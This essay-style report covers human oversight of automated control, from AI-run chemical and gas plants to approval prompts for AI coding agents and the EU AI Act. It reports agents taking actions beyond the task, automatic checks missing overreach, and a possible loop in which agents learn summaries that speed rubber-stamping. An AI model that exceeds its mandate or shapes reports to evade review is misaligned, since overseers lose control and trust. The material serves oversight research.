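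During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff say they are comfortable with it now, and one puts its reliability at "100%". I give more weight to the phone calls, because the operators had a working way to stop the software but were evidently unsure whether the decision was theirs.

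### From one column to a standard product

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Several coordinated AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases, corrosive impurities such as hydrogen sulphide. The agents are programs that adjust equipment, not language models. Engineers again trained them on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. Yokogawa reported a "significant decrease" in manual intervention but described the results as initial and still under evaluation.

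Yokogawa has sold AI control as a standard function of CENTUM, its main plant control system, since 19 November 2026, as announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The software runs inside the controller that already works the valves, and operators follow it on their usual screens like any other control loop, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). AI agents wrote Le Fil IA's summary, and nobody read it before publication. Including the function as standard makes it easier to adopt, but sales of the new version will not show how many plants have switched it on.

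The Canadian telecoms company TELUS has launched a reinforcement-learning system for cooling with the Vector Institute, a research centre, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is more cautious about commercial cooling as a whole. It describes the evidence from the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The two reviews also disagree on whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning, but the operator's role is the same either way.

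| Installation | Saving the companies report | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres, 2018 | About 30% of the energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| Luo and colleagues' two buildings | 9% and 13% of the cooling plants' energy | A conventional controller on alternate days |
| Yokkaichi | 40% of the steam for maintaining the liquid level | Manual control |
| Fadhili | 10–15% of steam and of amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases; about 5% of power | Not stated |

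The figures for the two buildings are the most convincing, although the researchers worked for the companies that built the system. They alternated the two controllers daily for three months, ignored the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar weather and demand. Trane had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to improve on. The 40 percent figure from Yokkaichi may well be accurate, but it comes from the supplier and its customer, and no outside group appears to have published an evaluation.

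Energy savings are also weak evidence that human oversight is working, because a plant could save steam for years while its operators gradually lost the ability to take over.

### What operators gain and lose

By the counterfactual test, the operators at Google and Yokkaichi control whether the AI runs, because they can switch it off and the plant will keep running. They have much less influence on any single action. If an operator needs ten minutes to understand a problem, as Johnsen and Park estimate, Google's software will have sent two more sets of instructions by then.

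The first of the five conditions is easier to meet for the people who set the limits. They can spend days on a limit, consult colleagues and test it on old data, which nobody can do for each of 288 decisions a day. They can also use engineering knowledge that a hurried approver would ignore. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommended a similar division of labour, in which reactors are switched automatically and people choose the voltages.

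The operator on shift may have less useful information. An odd valve movement used to be a reason to investigate, but it is a poor warning sign when the software regularly makes good moves that no person would think of. The software can also hide faults. Luo and colleagues found that theirs learned to compensate for some badly calibrated sensors. This saved energy, but it also illustrates Bainbridge's point that a good controller conceals a developing problem.

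The question of who has authority to stop the AI is simple to settle. A written rule that any operator may stop it at any time, without having to ask first or justify the decision afterwards, would have made the phone calls at Yokkaichi unnecessary. The rule is easy to justify where stopping the AI wastes only some steam.

Competence is the condition that suffers most, and how much this matters depends on what takes over when the AI stops. Google's data centres returned to automatic rules. Yokkaichi had no satisfactory automatic control for the two valves, so in what its staff call "normal" operation, operators presumably work them by hand. The plant therefore relies on a skill that its operators no longer practise. ENEOS Materials mentions the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's problems, and their successors may never have run the column manually for a whole shift.

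Bainbridge's remedy, regular hands-on control, would require little extra steam here. If the AI saves 40 percent of the steam, manual control uses about two-thirds more than the AI does. If each of five shift crews ran the column by hand for one hour a week, manual control would take up 5 of the week's 168 hours and raise the plant's steam use for this task by about 2 percent. The product might also vary a little more during those hours.

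Operators would not learn to handle a disturbance in an hour when the plant is running steadily, but the plant already has a simulator, which Yokogawa built to train the AI. They could use it to practise taking over when the column is already unstable, at least for the faults that the simulator's designers foresaw.

Automatic fallbacks also need regular use, because equipment wears, demand changes, and rules that worked well three years ago may no longer suit the plant. In the trial by Luo and colleagues, the conventional controller ran every other day, so everyone knew it still worked. A company that runs the AI all year loses this assurance unless it schedules some days on the conventional controller.

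### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary advice on AI in industrial plants and public utilities. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, led the work. The other agencies come from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

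CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish AI that gives recommendations from AI that directly influences control. Engineers can put recommendations through their existing procedures for approving changes. When AI directly influences control, the agencies warn that "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise plants to limit such control when there is no human in the loop. Where AI is updating the control logic, they recommend intervention points, where a person is brought in by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state.

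Read strictly, the advice to keep a human in the loop would return Google's operators to approving every cycle. Intervention points are a more practical reading, since the software can run by itself until something unusual happens. But they help only if the threshold leaves enough time to respond. If a reading moves towards its trip limit at a steady rate, then

*time to respond = (trip limit − threshold) ÷ rate of change.*

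A distillation column's liquid level might normally stay between 45 and 55 percent, with a trip at 80 percent. If a fault raises the level by 2 points a minute and the operator needs ten minutes to respond, the alarm threshold has to be 60 percent, just outside the normal range. If the level rises by 4 points a minute, the threshold has to be 40 percent, which is below the normal range, so the alarm would sound all day and operators would learn to ignore it. An intervention point is useless for a fault that fast, so the first response has to be automatic.

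The agencies also ask plants to decide in advance when to return to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. With such a threshold, an operator does not have to decide alone whether the software is misbehaving. When the plant does switch back, a failsafe should restore conventional automation or manual operation, and emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts with suppliers should state when AI functions can be switched off and give the plant control over this, especially now that suppliers include such functions as standard.

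Like Bainbridge, the guidance warns that staff may lose the ability to run equipment manually. It recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses, but does not specify how many hours of manual practice are enough.

Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent a plausible but false answer. The software at Yokkaichi outputs a valve setting, which a simple check can compare with a limit, but no such check exists for a language model's paragraph explaining why an alarm is harmless. Enbridge's analysts gave the control room an explanation of that kind, and the pumps kept running.

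Suppliers are also bringing language models into the engineering work around the plant. In December 2026 the American automation company Emerson (2026) announced agents that help engineers with process simulations and help refinery planners draw up production plans. The agents do not control equipment, and Emerson says users validate the results before acting on them. But an engineer might use such a simulation to choose a trip limit. If nobody checked the result independently, the language model would still have contributed to a safety decision.

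### A trip that does not depend on the AI

Many plants have a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves. It does nothing until a reading such as pressure crosses a fixed limit, and then it shuts the equipment down, whatever the main controller is doing. Staff at Yokkaichi cite their plant's safety instrumentation as a reason for not worrying about the AI. At Fadhili the safety and interlock functions remained fully intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. (An interlock prevents equipment from operating in an unsafe combination.)

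The main advantage is that nobody has to understand the AI to rely on the trip. Engineers can test it by feeding it a high reading and checking whether the valve closes. The trip also responds to the state of the plant, whereas Google's local check covered the instructions. An acceptable instruction can still have a bad result if a valve is stuck.

This protection depends on real independence. Suppose the AI drives the pressure to the trip limit once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. If the two failures are unrelated, the pressure goes past the limit unchecked about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that both systems use the same sensor, and that one in twenty of the AI's errors happens because the sensor reads too low. The safety system cannot respond to any of those, and the interval shrinks to about 170 years. (The figures are invented, and the result depends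 heavily on them. If the shared sensor caused only one in 200 of the AI's errors, the interval would be about 670 years.)

Even a fully independent trip does not detect harm that occurs within its limits. The AI could slowly wear out a pump, waste steam or let the product deteriorate without any reading crossing a safety limit. The trip also cannot respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, because nobody installed a sensor for it. Staff have to look for these problems in trends, product samples and inspections, and they need to know the process well enough to recognise them.

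Using the safety system to justify giving the AI more freedom carries a subtler risk. The most efficient setting is often close to a limit, so software that saves energy may also use up some of the safety margin. Each time it reaches the limit, the plant depends on the trip working. In the example above, if the AI reached the limit once a year instead of once every ten years, the 1,000 years would become 100. Plants should count trips and near misses under AI control and compare them with the years before. None of the companies' published accounts do this.

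Shutting down a distillation column is usually safe, though expensive. In other systems, an automatic shutdown can itself cause harm, as it did when power plants disconnected in the Iberian blackout.

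## Approving the actions of AI agents

Operators at Google's data centres stopped approving each of the cooling software's decisions because it took too much effort. People who supervise AI agents now face a similar problem, and it is harder to set limits for agents because some can do almost anything a person can do on a computer.

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal set by a user. Many agents choose the steps with a large language model and carry them out with "tools", such as software that runs commands or makes payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. A person approves every action at the highest level, while at the lowest the agent finishes the task alone and someone may audit its work afterwards.

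### From a proposal to an action

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a website. The model reads some files, finds a likely fault and proposes a command to fix it. Before the command runs, the software around the model compares it with a list of rules, which may allow it, block it or require approval. If it needs approval, the agent pauses and a prompt shows the command with buttons to accept or refuse it. If the programmer accepts, the software runs the command and passes the result to the model, which chooses the next step. If the programmer refuses, the model has to propose something else or stop. A payment or a change to a server's configuration can go through the same process.

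The prompt is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Many products also offer a "don't ask again" button, which turns one answer into a standing rule. A user who clicks it moves from being in the loop to being on the loop for all similar actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other designs, in which users attach comments to an approval or approve a whole plan instead of each step.

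Suppliers also choose which actions need human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the American AI company's original default, under which its programming agent asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a looser arrangement for scientific computing, in which agents can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project folders but need confirmation to write elsewhere or submit a computing job.

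A prompt may also tell the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any instructions. CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, adds an explanation in plain language, for example that a command will back up a database and leave the original unchanged. The explanation helps, but it appears to come from the agent itself, so the user still has no independent evidence of what the command will do.

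### What users do with the prompts

Users of Claude Code accept 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point worked that way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

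Experienced users hand over more. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study from February 2026. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns against 5 percent for new users. (These figures are Anthropic's, from the text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).)

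The two trends are compatible because a user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving steps to interrupting the agent, and the interruptions suggest that at least some of them are watching, though not necessarily that they interrupt at the right moments. Anthropic reports that interventions among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved, but they may also have stopped paying attention.

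### Two readings of a high acceptance rate

An acceptance rate of 97 percent could mean that users have stopped checking or that nearly all the proposals are sound. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, supports the first explanation, warning that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. Anthropic thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands, but also that many users click through them by reflex.

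As with a credit officer's override rate, the acceptance rate alone cannot show whether users review commands carefully. If 10 of every 10,000 proposed commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10 and accept 99.9 percent, while someone who approves every command without reading it would accept 100 percent. The 3 percent that users refuse may be mostly commands they found unnecessary rather than dangerous.

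Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. These rejections show that users read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they catch errors, since users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

To separate the two readings, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

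This is strong evidence for the first reading, with some reservations. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Other experiments found more careful reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the task.

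| Experiment | Reviewers who saw ordinary prompts | Requests they should have refused | Share of those they approved |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

Bad requests were far more common in the two smaller experiments, and the research on visual search found that people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. That may explain part of the gap, although the people and the tasks also differed. Yan's definition of a bad request is also debatable. Nearly nine in ten of these reviewers let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but few travellers would mind. But only about one in five let it announce publicly that the user was away.

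Better evidence would come from real work. A company could plant harmless test prompts in its developers' own projects and recheck a sample of the commands they accepted. It could also compare how long users spend on different commands. Users who approve a command that deletes a database as quickly as one that lists files are probably not reading either.

### The approval queue

Even a conscientious reviewer can run out of time. Suppose that a group of agents sends one person 100 requests an hour, and that a proper review takes 90 seconds. The work needed is

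*100 × 90 seconds = 9,000 seconds,*

or two and a half hours for every hour that passes. The reviewer can handle 40 requests properly and leaves 60 waiting. By the end of an eight-hour shift the backlog is 480 requests, another 12 hours of work. To keep up, the reviewer would have to spend no more than 36 seconds on each request, with no breaks and no other duties.

(A hundred requests an hour is a lot for one developer, since Anthropic writes of dozens or hundreds a day. It's more realistic for someone who supervises several agents.)

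The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some idea of how well people can review a request in 36 seconds. With a conventional prompt, participants took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier actions took 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5 percent. With a third display, which contained the same facts but described the combined effect of the agent's actions in one statement, participants took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2 percent, although the difference from the log could be due to chance. At roughly the pace the queue allows, these reviewers still approved about a quarter to a third of the unsafe requests.

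Adding reviewers helps, but three aren't quite enough for two and a half hours of review work per hour, because requests arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times), requests would wait about two minutes on average with three reviewers and about 20 seconds with four. An agent can't continue while it waits, so a long queue puts pressure on reviewers to decide faster.

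The alternative is for agents to ask for approval less often. If only 20 of the 100 requests needed a person, one reviewer could give each of them 90 seconds and have half the hour free. The other 80 would then need some other protection against mistakes.

### Standing rules and automatic checks

AI agents can ask for approval less often if users set rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, deferring most of the decisions. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but participants did not review the remaining prompts more carefully. They approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who had to approve every action.

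The reason for this result is unclear. Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Fewer prompts should also reduce fatigue, but the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people use the time they save to think harder. Participants reported feeling in control under all the designs.

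Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default used an automatic check in place of most approval prompts. A separate model reviews proposed actions and blocks any that look risky, and the agent then usually tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person must again decide whether to approve actions.

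In the experiment with paid testers, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 it missed. Using both would have raised the total to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point, but would have required people to answer every prompt. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed seem to have been hard for people too.

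The automatic check has had less success with real cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what staff wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic concluded that the check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves. A company that follows this advice needs reviewers who can still assess these changes carefully, even though they now see few prompts.

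### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Tired users may recover after a break, but lost skills are harder to restore. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, but the person who approves an agent's actions is usually also the person who wants the task finished, as the Citigroup trader was when 711 messages appeared on the screen.

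Experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Some users describe approving actions as mind-numbing. Studies of sustained AI use report weaker critical thinking and a loss of practised skills, and one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

The paper is more convincing about attention than about skill. Anthropic's testers, whom the paper does not discuss, became less careful within a single session. A gradual loss of skill is plausible, but writing an essay with a chatbot differs from checking an agent's commands, and a developer who reads unfamiliar code all day may well maintain some skills. The self-reports are also weak evidence, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had little insight into how they used AI advice.

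Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a quick "yes" from a tired user counts as a success. Training may then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage quicker approvals. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed the whole loop in a deployed product.

The paper proposes changes to the software and to how employers manage reviewers. The software could group related actions so that users review them together, or ask users for their own view before showing the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They could also plant errors to test reviewers, and avoid appointing reviewers who benefit from an approval. The paper recommends combining several of these measures because none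 is likely to be enough on its own.

Most of these proposals have not been tested on people who supervise agents. Recording one's own view first has worked in experiments with single decisions, but a developer seems unlikely to do it for the hundredth command of the day. Some of the proposed measurements are new, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer whose employer tracks response times can wait before clicking. The remedies also reduce the number of requests a reviewer can handle. With a ten-minute break every hour, the reviewer in the queue would get through 33 requests instead of 40.

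Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often across a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Anthropic's experienced users, who approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often, may be adapting rather well.

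A year-long trial could help decide the question. Two groups of developers would use the same agents, but one group would work without them one day a week. Researchers would occasionally plant faults to see which group caught more. Such studies of real work are rare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI for relying on artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for more empirical work.

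### Singapore's choice of checkpoints

Singapore's framework is based on the view that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the government launched it on 22 January 2026. The original version from IMDA advises organisations to require approval at "significant checkpoints". These include high-stakes decisions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a request for approval, such as when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own thresholds, such as a price above which purchases need approval.

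Requiring approval only for irreversible actions is a sensible way to shorten the queue, but the test is too broad for some agents. An agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible with every reply, and a reviewer who had to approve each one would be back to 100 requests an hour. A threshold for single payments, on the other hand, can be too narrow. If payments under €1,000 need no approval, a faulty agent that repeats a €900 payment 50 times spends €45,000 without approval. Knight Capital's individual orders were small too, so a limit on the running total is also needed.

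Since the May 2026 update, IMDA has suggested tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, because low override rates and short response times may be signs of rubber-stamping. Organisations can require a written justification for high-risk actions. The framework also recommends refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. This is right for a payment, which can usually wait, but it could be harmful when the agent is supposed to respond to an emergency.

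### Agents that pay and trade

In one of the framework's case studies, a person approves limits for a payroll agent instead of approving each payment. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses the agent to calculate salaries, check expense claims and pay staff. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the rules for expenses and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these limits. The director makes one decision a month, with time to prepare it. But a limit on the total would not reveal a swap of two employees' salaries, so someone should still compare individual payments with the previous month's.

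A large financial institution in Hong Kong uses an agent from the Singaporean company Cyber Sierra for compliance work. The agent fills in security questionnaires, which can contain hundreds of questions, and has cut the time from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. If a questionnaire has 300 questions and a person spends 90 seconds checking each answer, the review takes seven and a half hours. That is 30 times as long as the agent takes, but the whole process is still more than 90 hours shorter than before. A firm with such savings has ample time for a proper review, provided that it doesn't treat the 15 minutes as the new deadline.

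Existing trading rules limit how much a firm can rely on a person's approval. As written, the US market access rule applies to an AI agent's orders as it does to any others. In Europe, ESMA interprets the algorithmic-trading rules as requiring hard blocks, live monitoring and a kill function even when a firm's agent proposes trades for a person to accept.

The FCA found that compliance staff at some trading firms already struggle to challenge algorithms. Agents built on language models are likely to make this harder because they may take different steps each time they do the same task. FINRA's advice on soft blocks, which calls for written reasons and a separate review, would be a useful model for approving an agent's orders and payments. A firm could follow it if it sent staff only a few large payments a day, but not if it sent them 100 requests an hour.

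## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and the case against relying on it

Firms that use AI agents can still mostly decide how carefully people check the agents. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, limits that choice for systems it classes as high-risk, which include some AI in power, gas and water supply and AI that scores borrowers. The Act requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively. Critics doubt that people can do this, and argue that a law based on the assumption that they can makes bad systems easier to adopt.

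### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The act divides the oversight duty between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. If a grid operator buys control software, the supplier is the provider and the grid operator is the deployer.

Article 14 is mainly a design rule for providers. They have to build some oversight measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, and may specify others for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

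- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The requirement that a system halt "in a safe state" matters in a plant. Google's cooling software meets it easily because conventional rules take over when the software stops. A provider whose AI helps to balance a power grid has to consider what will balance the grid once someone stops the AI.

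Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Together the two articles cover four of the five conditions of real control, but not the fifth, time to decide. A lender that gives its staff 20 seconds per file would not break any explicit limit, though a court might hold that oversight can't be effective without enough time.

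A signature that takes a loan refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR is not enough to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Baum and Laux explain that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the decision process, while Article 14 requires someone who is prepared and able to correct that process.

### Which systems are high-risk

The act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. A safety component protects the infrastructure or people's safety but isn't needed for the infrastructure to run. One of the act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure. The list also includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless its purpose is to detect fraud.

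This leaves out much of industry and finance:

| System | On the high-risk list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that detects dangerous pressure in a gas network | Yes | It protects the gas supply |
| AI that scores loan applicants | Yes | It assesses creditworthiness |
| A controller that connects a shunt reactor at a fixed voltage | No | A simple fixed rule is not AI under the act |
| AI that saves energy in a data centre's cooling | Probably not | Its purpose is efficiency, not protection |
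| AI that runs a distillation column in a chemical plant | No | The list does not cover chemical production |
| AI that detects leaks in a crude-oil pipeline | No | The list covers gas but not oil |
| An AI agent that trades shares | No | The list does not cover trading |

Some of the industrial systems could still be high-risk if they are safety components of products such as machinery. Providers can claim an exemption for AI that does only preparatory or narrow procedural work, but not for systems that profile individuals, so a credit agency cannot avoid the act by calling its score "decision support".

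The duties for systems on the list were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Under the original text, most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A utility that keeps its control software for 20 years could therefore remain exempt for a long time.

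The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were originally supposed to deliver them by April 2025. The standards matter because "effectively overseen" is vague, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. For grid and credit systems, the provider generally assesses its own compliance. Without an agreed measure of effective oversight, that assessment could be as uninformative as the certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed.

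### Green's objection

The best-known case against such rules predates the final act. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents, including the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. He found three approaches to oversight and objected to each.

| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
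|---|---:|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | People who are free to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

He defines oversight as a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular result, and argues that people cannot do this reliably. London police judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often detaining defendants whom a risk-assessment tool had recommended for release. They were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

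Studies that Green cites found that automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine, so Article 14's requirement that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of the bias is a weak remedy. Explanations, which are supposed to help people interpret an output, sometimes made them trust wrong advice more.

I think the evidence better supports the claim that people often don't oversee algorithms well than the claim that they can't. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors, as he acknowledges. A judge's mistaken override is also harder to identify than a police officer's acceptance of a false match, because judges have to weigh things the tool leaves out. And most of the studies concern decisions about individuals, so we can learn only a limited amount about control rooms from them. But the later experiments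 on bankers, personnel staff and users of AI agents have mostly strengthened his case.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the tool. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a tool that may not change any sentences cannot improve them, so there is no reason to use it.

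The same promise of discretion can protect an agency from criticism. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when people raised concerns, it described the result as a "second opinion" that staff would review. The agency could therefore credit the algorithm for successes and still shift responsibility for failures to its staff.

In place of these rules, he proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it, in two stages:

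1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and shows that it is accurate and fair. If people are to oversee it, the agency also needs experimental evidence that they can, first from laypeople and then from the staff who will do the job.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without its approval.

Until an agency proves otherwise, regulators should assume that the oversight does not work.

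The first stage would transfer well to industry. Many plants already have simulators, so a supplier could test whether operators notice when its AI gives bad advice. The second stage fits less well, since a city council has little to contribute to a decision about a refinery's control software. A safety regulator could review the evidence instead.

As adopted, the AI Act requires lenders to assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their oversight measures in that assessment. Operators of critical infrastructure are exempt from this assessment. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a trial with the people who will oversee the system, or sets a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

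### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technological system's reputation, and the people who designed and managed it, by absorbing the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument operators relied on misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Newspapers nonetheless blamed "human error", and even the presidential commission, which described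 systemic problems, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Official penalties in the industrial and financial cases do not follow this pattern. Regulators fined Knight Capital and Citigroup for their accidents, and also brought cases against companies over the Marshall spill and the Iberian blackout.

Companies paid, as expected, because these regulators mainly supervise companies. But Citigroup publicly blamed one person's error, and the head of the NTSB publicly ridiculed Enbridge's staff. The public record contains little about what employers did to the staff involved, and losing a job can be a heavier penalty for a person than a fine is for a bank.

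The Enbridge operators and the Citigroup trader were not clear examples of what Elish describes either, because they could have changed the outcome. The concept fits better where the person had less control. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial-recognition match, the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, insisted that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed".

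The 2018 Uber crash is a mixed case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She had been looking away from the road, but Uber had assigned her to monitor a car that rarely needed intervention and that warned her too late.

Under the AI Act, providers and deployers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. That should discourage companies from leaving the problem to their overseers. But Article 26 also requires the company to assign oversight to someone, and nothing in the article prevents the company from publicly blaming that person.

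### The most dangerous level of reliability

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have concluded that reliable but imperfect systems are the hardest to supervise, which makes the law's oversight duty harder to meet. People stay alert when a system often makes mistakes, and a nearly perfect system hardly needs them. A system between these extremes is right often enough that people stop checking it, but it still makes enough mistakes to do harm.

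An invented example shows how an improvement in the machine can make the results worse:

| System | Mistakes in 10,000 decisions | Share the supervisor catches | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Often wrong | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Usually right | 300 | 20% | 240 |
| Nearly perfect | 50 | 0% | 50 |

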